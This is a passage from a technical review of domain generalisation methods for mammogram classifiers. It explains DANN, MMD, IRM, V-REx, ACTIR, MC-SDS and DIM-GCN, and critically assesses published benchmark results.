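$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{d}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{dom}}(d\circ\Phi)$$

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, which lets standard software train all of this in one pass. The layer sits between the encoder and the domain classifier and passes features forward unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, so an encoder update that would have helped the domain classifier hurts it instead.

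If training succeeds, the domain classifier can do no better than guess. DANN therefore holds equal the overall distribution of features, $P(\Phi(X))$.

The justification for these penalties is a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues that bounds a classifier's error on a new domain. Apart from terms that shrink as the data grow, the bound is the sum of the error on the training domain, the distance between the two domains' feature distributions, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier could reach on both domains. Developers can estimate the distance as $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the domains apart. The estimate is 0 when that classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. DANN reduces the distance, but the lowest combined error can rise as the distance falls, and nobody can measure that error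 without labels from the new domain.

Ganin and colleagues designed DANN for domain adaptation. In domain generalisation, the domain classifier can only compare the training hospitals with one another, so making them indistinguishable doesn't guarantee that a new hospital will look the same.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the gap between two sets of features directly, without a domain classifier. It needs a similarity between feature vectors, for example $k(u,v)=e^{-\|u-v\|^2}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Write $\bar k(A,B)$ for the average similarity between a case from hospital A and one from hospital B. Then

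$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k(A,A)+\bar k(B,B)-2\,\bar k(A,B)$$

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, which is 0 for half of hospital A's cases and 1 for the other half, but always 0.5 at hospital B. The average is 0.5 at both hospitals, so comparing averages would miss the difference. The average similarity is 0.68 within A, 1 within B and 0.78 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.13. With this kind of similarity, the MMD is zero only if the whole distributions match, so MMD and DANN both aim to make the feature's distribution the same at both hospitals.

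### Why this fails when cancer rates differ

Suppose 50% of cases are malignant at one hospital and 10% at another, and the features have exactly the same distribution at both. Any classifier that uses only those features calls the same share of cases malignant at both hospitals. Call this share $q$. At the first hospital, at least $|0.5-q|$ of the answers are wrong, because each wrong answer can account for only one case of the difference between the share called malignant and the true share. At the second, at least $|q-0.1|$ are wrong. Together,

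$$|0.5-q|+|q-0.1|\;\ge\;0.4$$

Suppose 50% of cases are malignant at one hospital and 10% at another. A classifier that labels 30% of cases malignant at both hospitals is wrong on at least 20% of cases at each. If it labels 10% malignant at both, it could be perfect at the second hospital but would miss at least four fifths of the cancers at the first.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general version in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, a study of fairness between groups of people. If a classifier gives positive answers to two groups at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups sum to at least the difference between their true rates. If the positive rates differ, this minimum falls by the difference between them. For example, if the true malignancy rates at two hospitals differ by 40 percentage points, a classifier that calls 40% of cases malignant at one hospital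 and 20% at the other has error rates that sum to at least 20%.

A related theorem refers to the features themselves. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that

$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_1,Y_2)-d_{JS}(\Phi_1,\Phi_2)\Big)^2$$

whenever the labels differ at least as much as the features do. Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the error rates in the two domains, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For rates of 50% and 10% and perfectly matched features, this minimum is only about 0.07, far below 0.4, and Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always the tightest. But it does show the minimum rising as the features match more closely.

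The size of the problem depends on how much cancer rates differ between the datasets. Tsue and colleagues' American and British test sets had cancer rates of 0.9% and 31.4%, so a classifier with matched features would have error rates summing to at least 0.305. For two ordinary screening programmes with 5 and 10 cancers per 1,000 women, the minimum is 0.005, which is far below the usual false-alarm rate. The problem arises mainly when researchers pool datasets that have been enriched with cancers to different degrees, as public mammography datasets often are. Sampling so that cancers make up the same share of each hospital's images before calculating the penalty removes this particular conflict.

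Even when cancer rates are equal, matching features across hospitals can still mix up positive and negative cases. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each case is a single number. In one domain the numbers run from −1 to 0, and the upper half are positive. In the other they run from 1 to 2, and the lower half are positive. An encoder that adds 1 in the first domain and subtracts 1 in the second makes both run from 0 to 1, so they match perfectly. But the positive cases of each domain then overlap with the negative cases of the other, so any classifier's error rates in the two domains sum to exactly 1. Such a mix-up between training hospitals would be detectable from the high error on their cancer labels, but an unseen hospital has no labels to check against.

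Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images that contain the ten digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten or so iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training collection kept rising.

### Matching within each diagnosis

The usual remedy is to compare malignant cases only with malignant cases, and benign only with benign. Class-conditional DANN (C-DANN) does this by holding $P(\Phi(X)\mid Y=y)$ equal across hospitals for each label $y$, which allows cancer rates to differ between hospitals. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) also favours conditional matching. It calls methods that match overall features while minimising training error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

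If the match is exact, a classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity at every training hospital, whatever the threshold. Zhao and Gordon cite earlier proofs that an imperfect classifier with this property cannot also predict correct probabilities at every hospital when their cancer rates differ. A hospital that knows its own cancer rate can fix its probabilities with the Bayes' rule correction.

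Matching within each diagnosis has two drawbacks in mammography. It requires enough cancers from each hospital to estimate a distribution, and a small dataset such as INbreast has only a few dozen. It also penalises real differences between cancers as if they came from the scanner. In the DREAM data, for example, in-situ cancers, which often appear as calcifications, were more common among the American cases than among the Swedish ones. To make the malignant cases match, an encoder would have to blur the distinction between calcifications and masses.

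### Equal meaning: invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, allow the features to be more common at one hospital than another, as long as they mean the same thing everywhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires one classifier $w$ to be the best possible at every training hospital:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

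For the usual measures of error, this means $E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$ must be the same at every hospital where the feature value $h$ occurs. Two images with the same features must have the same probability of cancer, whichever hospitals they come from.

Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every hospital each time the encoder changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ outputs the final score and $w$ is a single number fixed at 1:

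$$\min_\Phi\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error at hospital $e$. If so, the fixed classifier isn't the best one there. For example, a classifier might give every image a 0.9 probability of cancer, a score of 2.2 in log odds. At a hospital where 90% of cases are malignant, the gradient is zero. Where 60% are, it is (0.9 − 0.6) × 2.2 = 0.66, and the penalty is its square, 0.43.

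This approximation has known weaknesses. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) notes that IRMv1 cannot distinguish between solutions with zero training error, so in that case it has the same possible solutions as ERM. If a network has memorised its training images, rescaling its scores does not lower its loss at any hospital, so its penalty is zero. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that the guarantee for linear classifiers holds only if there are more training domains than misleading features. Scanners and hospitals differ in so many ways that five or six datasets may be too few.

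### Equal risks: V-REx

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, the variance of the risks across the $m$ training domains:

$$\min\;\sum_{e=1}^{m}R^e\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1,\dots,R^m\big)$$

V-REx adds a variance term to the training objective to make the average error equal across hospitals. A cue whose link to the label varies between hospitals usually produces more errors at some hospitals than at others, so a classifier with equal errors probably doesn't rely on it. DIM-GCN, a 2022 mammogram classifier that encodes disease and hospital effects separately, also uses a variance term.

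Equal performance across hospitals is sometimes easiest to reach by doing worse at the best one. The paper defends this with an experiment on coloured digits, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. The digit's shape gives the right answer 75% of the time. Its colour gives the right answer 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. ERM was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% accurate in the test domain. V-REx was less accurate in training, at 71.5%, but reached 68.7% in the test domain, where IRM reached 66.9%.

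V-REx can perform poorly when one domain is harder than another for reasons no classifier can fix. According to the V-REx paper, the penalty can then force equally bad predictions in every domain. Schaffter and colleagues thought their Swedish exams were easier to classify than their American ones, and equalising the risks would mean giving up the better performance on the Swedish exams.

Cancer rates affect the risks too. A classifier that ignores the image and always predicts the local cancer rate has an average error of 0.03 in a screening programme with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, but 0.69 in a dataset where half the cases are malignant. V-REx would penalise that gap even though the scanner did not cause it.

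### What the penalties do with a scanner shortcut

The differences are easier to see in the earlier example, where two hospitals have cancer rates of 80% and 20%, and 75% of malignant masses and 25% of benign ones are spiculated. A good penalty would accept a classifier that uses only the margin and reject one that also uses the hospital.

| Held equal | Margin only | Margin and hospital |
|---|---|---|
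| Overall features (DANN, MMD) | Unequal: 65% and 35% of masses are spiculated | Unequal |
| Features within each diagnosis (C-DANN) | Equal | Unequal |
| Chance of cancer given the features (IRM) | Unequal: 92% and 43% of spiculated masses are malignant | Equal: the hospitals have no feature values in common |
| Risk (V-REx) | Equal: 0.56 at both | Equal: 0.42 at both |

Only matching features within each diagnosis selects the right classifier. IRM selects the shortcut instead, because its condition compares cases with the same feature value at different hospitals. When the features include the hospital, no value occurs at both, so the condition can't rule out the shortcut. The practical version, IRMv1, penalizes neither classifier here and therefore selects the shortcut, which has lower error.

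*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes the same limitation in general terms. If $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in all domains and only the images differ, every predictor counts as invariant, so there is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM. Mammograms come close to this case, because Tsue and colleagues' network could usually distinguish American from British exams.

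V-REx fails here only because the example is symmetrical. If 40% of the second hospital's cases were malignant, the classifier with the shortcut would have risks of 0.42 and 0.55, while the classifier that uses only the margin could still have a risk of 0.56 at both hospitals. V-REx would then favour the margin-only classifier if $\beta$ were above about 40 and the shortcut classifier if it were smaller, so the result depends on the choice of $\beta$.

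### When the disease causes the image

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, assume that the label $Y$ causes part of the image, as is the case with biopsy labels. Another part comes from an unobserved factor $Z$, such as the look a scanner gives its images. A hidden common cause $U$ links $Z$ to $Y$, and only the distribution of $U$ may change between domains. In mammography, $U$ could be the hospital, which determines both the equipment and the mix of patients.

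Their method, ACTIR, learns a stable score $g(X)$, which should depend only on parts of the image that $Z$ doesn't affect, and unstable features $h(X)$, which should capture the rest. The prediction for domain $e$ is

$$f^e(X)=g(X)+M^e h(X)$$

where $M^e$ is a set of weights specific to that domain. At an unseen hospital, the classifier uses $g$ alone. Nobody observes $Z$, so training relies on a consequence of the causal assumptions: $g(X)$ and $h(X)$ must be independent given $Y$. Among malignant cases, the look of the scanner should carry no information about the tumour's margin, and likewise among benign ones.

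Independence is hard to measure, so the penalty enforces a weaker condition:

$$E\big[\,g\cdot(h-E[h\mid Y])\,\big]=0$$

The term in brackets is the part of $h$ that the diagnosis doesn't explain, and it should be uncorrelated with $g$. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that $g$ and $h$ have separated correctly, as Jiang and Veitch acknowledge. The assumption would fail if, for example, patients at the hospital with the older scanner had larger tumours.

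ACTIR was tested on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. Three hospitals supplied the training data, a fourth supplied data for choosing settings, and the fifth supplied the test data. Averaged over five runs, accuracy at the test hospital was 77.7% for ACTIR, 71.6% for IRM and 70.8% for ERM. The standard errors were between 1.7 and 2.8 points, so the gain is probably real, but it comes from a single test hospital.

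The share of positive cases was the same in every domain of that experiment. The theory that makes $g$ the best invariant predictor everywhere also requires equal shares. Jiang and Veitch expect ACTIR to help when the shares differ, and they tried it on four collections of photographs with different mixes of objects. It beat ERM by 2.4 and 1.5 points on two and was 0.1 to 0.2 points behind on the other two. Cancer rates can differ widely between mammography datasets, which the theory does not allow.

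### How hard ordinary training is to beat

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain generalisation methods, mostly tested with their own choices of network, data and settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ERM, under equal conditions on seven image collections, none of them medical. The comparison involved training 45,900 networks in total, with one domain hidden at a time. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains, in percent, for ERM, the methods described above and CORAL, which matches only the mean and covariance of the features.

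| Method | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen on a held-out training domain | Settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. On four standard collections, their ERM also beat the best results they found in earlier papers. They suspect that a larger network, stronger image variation and careful tuning explain this, and note that the same changes might improve rival methods.

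Much of IRM's apparent success on coloured digits depends on how its settings are chosen. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using images from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%, averaged over the domains. When they used only the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. A developer preparing a classifier for an unknown hospital has no images from that hospital to tune on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

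V-REx was not among the nine methods, but *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports results for it on four of the collections. With settings chosen on the training domains, V-REx did about as well as ERM, averaging 70.6% against 70.7%.

### IRM and V-REx on mammograms

In March 2025, Vo and colleagues extended this comparison to whole mammograms, with the Egyptian CDD-CESM and the Swedish CSAW-CC as the unseen datasets. They trained two networks, the older ResNet34 and the more modern ConvNeXt-tiny, first on small crops of lesions and background and then on whole images. The table gives all their AUCs. "ERM, IRM code" means the IRM program with its penalty set to zero.

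| Network | Training | CBIS-DDSM (seen) | EMBED (seen) | CDD-CESM (unseen) | CSAW-CC (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | ERM | 0.785 | 0.524 | 0.740 | 0.664 |
| ResNet34 | ERM, IRM code | 0.788 | 0.630 | 0.652 | 0.549 |
| ResNet34 | V-REx | 0.797 | 0.641 | 0.672 | 0.628 |
| ResNet34 | IRM | 0.460 | 0.391 | 0.436 | 0.495 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | ERM | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | ERM, IRM code | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.798 | 0.669 |
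| ConvNeXt-tiny | V-REx | 0.775 | 0.748 | 0.785 | 0.596 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | IRM | 0.590 | 0.604 | 0.709 | 0.580 |

ERM had the highest AUC on both unseen datasets with both networks. Switching from ResNet34 to ConvNeXt-tiny raised ERM's AUC by 0.092 on the Egyptian images and by 0.063 on the Swedish ones.

The IRM results are weak evidence for or against IRM as a principle. With ResNet34, IRM's AUC was below 0.5 even on new patients from the training datasets, so the network had not learned the task. Vo and colleagues saw performance drop sharply once they applied the penalty. They suspect underfitting and think IRM needed better settings.

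The comparison between V-REx and ERM is also not entirely clear. IRM with its penalty set to zero should be close to ERM, but with ConvNeXt-tiny its AUC was 0.034 lower than ERM's on the Egyptian data and 0.058 lower on the Swedish data. Something other than the penalty therefore reduced performance. One possibility is that the IRM code gives a small dataset as much weight as a large one.

If V-REx shares this handicap, the version of ERM in the IRM code is the fairer comparison. V-REx scored 0.020 and 0.079 higher than that version on the two unseen datasets with ResNet34, but 0.013 and 0.073 lower with ConvNeXt-tiny. Because the sign of the difference changes with the network and each figure appears to come from a single training run, these results don't show whether the variance penalty helps or harms.

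The reduced resolution is another limitation. Vo and colleagues note that other researchers got better results with larger images, and a penalty can't favour a sign of disease that was lost when the image was shrunk.

Vo and colleagues also made activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. In the images with good results, both ERM and V-REx usually highlighted the correct region, but ERM sometimes highlighted other parts of the breast or the background. In the failures, both highlighted wrong regions. Vo and colleagues call V-REx promising, partly because of these maps. But the maps are much weaker evidence than the AUCs, because Vo and colleagues show only a small selection of images and don't count how often each method highlighted the lesion.

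### Dropping channels that reveal the scanner

The penalties so far act on the encoder's final features or on the predictions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Mammogram Classification by Suppressing Domain-Specific Features*, intervene in the layers before that. Each layer of their network produces a stack of grids called channels, each of which responds to a different pattern in the image. Their method, MC-SDS, attaches a domain classifier to several layers, with a gradient reversal layer in front of it. The score of channel $j$ is

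$$s_j = W_j\cdot\max(F_j)$$

where $\max(F_j)$ is the strongest response anywhere in the channel and $W_j$ is the weight that the domain classifier gives it as evidence for the image's true source. MC-SDS sets the channels above a learned threshold to zero. It does this at one randomly chosen layer for each image, and only during training, so the network has to learn to manage without those channels.

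In a second step, MC-SDS uses a Fourier transform to split the remaining signal into low frequencies, which hold smooth variations in brightness, and high frequencies, which hold edges. It adds random noise to the low frequencies, with more noise where images in the batch differ more, and leaves the high frequencies unchanged. The idea is that the scanner's style lies mostly in the low frequencies and the outline of a lesion in the high ones.

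Chen and colleagues used INbreast and two private hospital datasets, training on two and testing on the third each time. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Hospital 1 (513 images, Siemens and GE) | Hospital 2 (956 images, Hologic) | INbreast (410 images) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 72.90 | 74.48 | 75.61 | 74.33 |
| Best rival method (CausEB) | 75.30 | 76.40 | 75.20 | 75.63 |
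| Channel dropping only | 74.85 | 78.13 | 78.54 | 77.17 |
| Low-frequency noise only | 73.89 | 77.24 | 78.59 | 76.57 |
| MC-SDS (both) | 75.82 | 78.87 | 79.76 | 78.15 |

The gain over plain training averages 3.8 points and appears on all three datasets. On INbreast, it amounts to 17 more correct images out of 410. Four of the eight rival methods that Chen and colleagues tested had a lower average than plain training, which fits the earlier findings of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

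Chen and colleagues seem to have used results on the test datasets to choose how much of the spectrum to disturb, because the best value they tried gives exactly their final average of 78.15%. This can't explain much of the gain, since even the worst value gave 77.23%. A bigger problem is that they report only accuracy. Without AUCs, it is unclear whether MC-SDS ranks cases better. The images were also only 224 by 224 pixels.

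One conference reviewer described MC-SDS as a combination of two existing methods, DomainDrop and ALOFT, and asked for a direct comparison. Chen and colleagues replied that DomainDrop removes a fixed share of channels while MC-SDS adapts to each image, but they did not add the comparison. They also did not test DANN, MMD, IRM or V-REx.

Differences in cancer rates could cause errors in MC-SDS as well. In the two-hospital example, 65% of masses at one hospital are spiculated and 35% at the other, so a channel that detects spiculation identifies the hospital 65% of the time. The domain classifier would give that channel some weight, and MC-SDS might then drop a real sign of cancer. Chen and colleagues leave the imbalance between benign and malignant cases to future work.

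## Encoding disease and hospital effects separately

A model can encode hospital effects in separate features that help describe the image but are not used for diagnosis. Training penalties instead try to keep those effects out of the classifier's features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) used separate features in DIM-GCN, which classifies small crops around breast masses, in *Domain Invariant Model with Graph Convolutional Network for Mammogram Classification*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) revised the theory and renamed the model DarMo in *Learning Domain-Agnostic Representation for Disease Diagnosis*. Both versions are variational auto-encoders with extra structure.

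### The variational auto-encoder

An auto-encoder consists of an encoder, which reduces an image to a list of numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the image from that list. The list is much shorter than the image, so the encoder has to keep whatever matters most for an accurate copy. These numbers are called latent variables because nobody measures them directly; the network infers them from the pixels.

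In a variational auto-encoder (VAE), the encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent variable instead of one exact value. During training, the software draws a random value $v$ from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder works from the drawn value. With $\hat x$ for the decoder's copy of the image $x$, the loss for one image is

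$$\|x-\hat x\|^2\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(v\mid x)\,\|\,p(v)\big)$$

The first part, the reconstruction term, adds up the squared differences in brightness over all pixels. The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares $q(v\mid x)$, the encoder's distribution for this image, with $p(v)$, the prior, which doesn't depend on the image. The usual prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one latent variable, the KL term is then

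$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

If $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for every image, this penalty is zero, but the variable is pure noise and doesn't help the decoder. If the variable instead separates two kinds of image, with a mean of 0.9 for one, −0.9 for the other and a standard deviation of 0.44 for both, the penalty is about 0.82 per image. Training a VAE therefore favours dropping any information that doesn't reduce the rest of the loss by more than it adds to the penalty, and discourages storing the same information twice.

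Both terms come from a single aim, which is to find a model that gives the training images a high probability. Calculating that probability exactly would mean averaging over every possible $v$, which takes too long. VAEs instead maximise a quantity that can never exceed it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;E_{q(v\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid v)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(v\mid x)\,\|\,p(v)\big)$$

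The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and $p(v\mid x)$, the correct distribution of the latent variables given the image. Raising the bound therefore improves the model, the encoder or both. If the pixel noise is Gaussian, the first term on the right is the negative squared error, up to constants.

Nothing in an ordinary VAE assigns one variable to the tumour and another to the scanner. A single variable could mix the two.

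### DIM-GCN's assumptions about the image

DIM-GCN adds structure by assuming a particular way in which a mammogram comes about. The disease status $y$ produces the macroscopic features $a$, such as the shape and margin of the mass, and the microscopic features $s$, such as its texture. The hospital $d$ produces the domain features $z$. All three groups together produce the image $x$, and $a$ alone produces the clinical attributes $A$ that radiologists record. As a formula,

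$$p(x,y,A,a,s,z\mid d)=p(y)\,p(a\mid y)\,p(s\mid y)\,p(z\mid d)\,p(x\mid a,s,z)\,p(A\mid a)$$

Only $p(z\mid d)$ changes from one hospital to another. In Castro and colleagues' terms, the graph allows acquisition shift but not prevalence or manifestation shift. It also assumes that radiologists everywhere describe the same mass in the same words.

These are strong assumptions for mammography. The formula has the same $p(y)$ at every hospital, although cancer rates often differ widely between datasets. It therefore rules out the shortcut in the earlier two-hospital example, because the look of a scanner can't predict cancer in the pooled data if disease and hospital are unrelated. Jiang and Veitch's graph, in contrast, links disease and hospital through a hidden common cause. Neither version of the DIM-GCN paper reports the share of malignant masses at its three private hospitals, so it is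 hard to judge how badly the real data violate the assumption of equal cancer rates.

### Why the image links disease and hospital

Even if disease and hospital are unrelated, they become correlated when conditioned on the image. Wang and colleagues say this is why ordinary training mixes the two.

Suppose half of all masses have an indistinct margin and, independently, half of all images come from a scanner that softens edges. An image shows a soft edge if either is true. The four combinations of margin and scanner are equally likely, and three of them give a soft edge. Two of those three include an indistinct margin, so the probability that a soft-edged mass has an indistinct margin is 2/3. That probability is 1/2 if the image came from the softening scanner and 1 if it came from the other scanner. Among soft-edged images, knowing which scanner was used therefore helps predict whether the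 mass has an indistinct margin.

An ordinary network trained on these images might learn the average answer, 2/3. At a new hospital where every scanner softens edges, all masses look soft, and the right answer for each is 1/2. The network would overestimate how many margins are indistinct, even though the patients and their tumours had not changed.

DIM-GCN tries to explain each image with both causes at once, but it simplifies the problem. Its encoder approximates the correct distribution of the latent variables by a product:

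$$q(z,s,a\mid x,d)=q(s,a\mid x)\;q(z\mid x,d)$$

Encoding the two separately treats disease features and domain features as independent given the image, but in the example they are dependent. The product of the two distributions can't represent the conclusion that either the margin or the scanner made the edge soft. The approximation does little harm if each image contains enough detail to identify both the margin and the scanner, for example because the softening scanner also blurs the rest of the breast, but it is worse for ambiguous images.

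### One mass through training

One example input is a crop of a spiculated, malignant mass from the first of three training hospitals. The software resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, sometimes flips it horizontally, and passes it to two encoders.

The first encoder, which Wang and colleagues call the relevant encoder, produces $a$ and $s$. It is a ResNet34 with weights shared across all hospitals. It receives the pixels but not the hospital's name.

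The second, the irrelevant encoder, produces $z$ and does receive the hospital's identity. Most of its weights are also common to all hospitals, but its batch normalisation layers have separate settings for each one. Batch normalisation takes a feature $f$ inside the network, subtracts its mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result $\hat f$ by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. In DIM-GCN, each hospital $d$ has its own pair:

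$$f_d=\gamma_d\,\hat f+\beta_d$$

Suppose the feature has the value 7 for this mass, the batch mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalized value is $\hat f=1$. If training has given hospital 1 a scale of 1.5 and a shift of 0.2, the next layer receives 1.7. If hospital 2 has a scale of 0.5 and a shift of −1, the next layer receives −0.5. Later layers can therefore treat the same pattern differently depending on which hospital the image came from. This adds far fewer parameters than giving each hospital a complete encoder, which Wang and colleagues also tried, because a layer with 64 features needs only 128 extra numbers per hospital.

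The idea comes from domain adaptation. *Domain-Specific Batch Normalization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Chang, You and colleagues, 2019) gave each domain its own normalisation layers and shared all other weights. *Generalizable multi-task, multi-domain deep segmentation of sparse pediatric imaging datasets* (2022) explains why a single shared normalisation layer can fail. If a feature averages 3 at one hospital and −3 at another, the overall mean is 0, so subtracting it leaves the difference between the hospitals unchanged. Subtracting each hospital's own mean removes that difference.

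Chang and colleagues used these layers to bring the domains together so that one classifier could work for all of them. DIM-GCN uses them for almost the opposite purpose, in the branch that is supposed to record differences between hospitals. The classifier never receives that branch's output. The relevant encoder has ordinary normalisation layers, with no correction for the hospital.

Three further networks use the latent variables:

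- The decoder receives $a$, $s$ and $z$ and rebuilds the crop.
- The attribute branch receives only $a$ and predicts the recorded attributes, here a spiculated margin and an irregular shape. It is a graph convolutional network, which takes account of attributes that tend to occur together.
- The classifier receives $a$ and $s$ and predicts whether the mass is malignant.

Training then adjusts all the networks together to reduce a combined loss, and the software moves on to the next batch.

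### The combined loss

The loss for hospital $d$ has four parts, each averaged over that hospital's images:

$$\mathcal L^d=\mathcal L^d_{\text{KL}}+\mathcal L^d_{\text{rec}}+\mathcal L^d_{\text{attr}}+\mathcal L^d_{\text{cls}}$$

The reconstruction part is the squared error of the rebuilt crop. The attribute and classification parts are the usual logarithmic errors. The KL part is a sum of two divergences, one for each encoder:

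$$\mathcal L^d_{\text{KL}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s,a\mid x)\,\|\,p(s,a)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,d)\,\|\,p(z\mid d)\big)$$

The prior for $a$ and $s$ is the same normal distribution for every hospital. The prior for $z$ depends on the hospital, and a small network computes it from the hospital's identity.

Finally, DIM-GCN adds a variance term like the one in V-REx, which grows when the attribute and classification errors differ between hospitals:

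$$\mathcal L=\sum_d\mathcal L^d+\beta\Big(\mathrm{Var}\{\mathcal L^d_{\text{attr}}\}+\mathrm{Var}\{\mathcal L^d_{\text{cls}}\}\Big)$$

This $\beta$ is a weight, unrelated to the shift in batch normalisation, and Wang and colleagues set it to 1. The term is probably weak at that weight. If the classification errors at three hospitals were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their variance would be 0.007, while their sum would be 1.2. In the earlier V-REx example, the weight had to be above about 40 for the model to reject the shortcut.

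The 2023 version omits the variance term from its final loss. But its appendix still gives $\beta=1$, and its main AUCs are identical to those of DIM-GCN with the term included, so the model behind those results probably used the term.

The four main parts of the loss have equal weight in the formula, but their values are on different scales. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.1 at every pixel gives a summed squared error of about 500 over a crop's 50,176 pixels, while classification errors are usually below 1. Averaging over the pixels instead of summing would reduce the 500 to 0.01. The written loss therefore doesn't fully determine how strongly each part affects training.

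### What remains at an unseen hospital

To make a diagnosis at an unseen hospital, DIM-GCN needs only the relevant encoder and the classifier, so it discards the irrelevant encoder, the priors and the decoder. The attribute branch is optional and can predict shape and margin alongside the diagnosis.

The irrelevant encoder couldn't process the new images properly anyway, because its normalisation layers have a scale and a shift for each training hospital but none for this one. So $z$ never captures the effect of the new scanner, and nothing subtracts that effect from the image. The remaining network is a ResNet34 with a classifier on top, much like the one ERM trains. DIM-GCN can do better than ERM only if the extra networks led the relevant encoder to learn different weights, and those weights make it insensitive to scanners absent from the training data.

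### What keeps the features separate

Besides their theorem, Wang and colleagues give two practical reasons why the groups should separate. First, the groups have different roles, because only $a$ and $s$ reach the classifier and only $a$ reaches the attribute branch. Second, all hospitals share the relevant encoder, so its output shouldn't contain the effects of any one hospital.

The first reason guarantees less than it seems to, and the second is weak. ERM also uses one encoder for all hospitals, yet it learns shortcuts. A shared encoder receives the whole image, including any traces of the scanner, so it can identify the hospital without a hospital label.

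| Aim | What DIM-GCN uses | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier doesn't use $z$ | No connection from $z$ to the classifier | Guaranteed |
| $a$ and $s$ contain signs of disease | Classification and attribute errors | Trained directly |
| $a$, $s$ and $z$ together describe the image | Reconstruction error | Trained directly |
| $z$ contains hospital effects | Separate normalisation and prior for each hospital | Encouraged |
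| $a$ and $s$ contain no hospital effects | KL and variance terms | Encouraged indirectly |
| $z$ contains no signs of disease | KL cost of storing information twice | Encouraged indirectly |

The fifth row matters most for shortcuts, and the KL term is the best reason to expect success there. Suppose one variable in $s$ identified which of two hospitals an image came from, with means of 0.9 and −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. That would add 0.82 per image to the KL term, as calculated above. Encoding the same information in $z$ can add nothing, because the prior for $z$ can have a different mean at each hospital. The decoder can get the look of the scanner from either $s$ or $z$, so moving that information to $z$ lowers the loss.

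Without the hospital encoded, the classifier would lose its shortcut, but its error would rise by less than the penalty for encoding the hospital. In the earlier two-hospital example, knowing the hospital reduced the average classification error by 0.14, which doesn't justify a penalty of 0.82 if the terms have equal weight. A fainter code for the hospital would reduce the penalty, but it would also help the classifier less. By the same comparison, the margin wouldn't be worth encoding for the classifier alone, since it reduces the classification error by only 0.13. It can be worth encoding because the attribute branch and the decoder also need it.

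This argument has limits. The prior removes the penalty only for encoding a hospital's typical look. Variation within a hospital, such as a change of exposure settings, incurs the same penalty in $z$ as in $s$. The balance also depends on the scale of each loss term, and training might not find the solution with the lowest loss.

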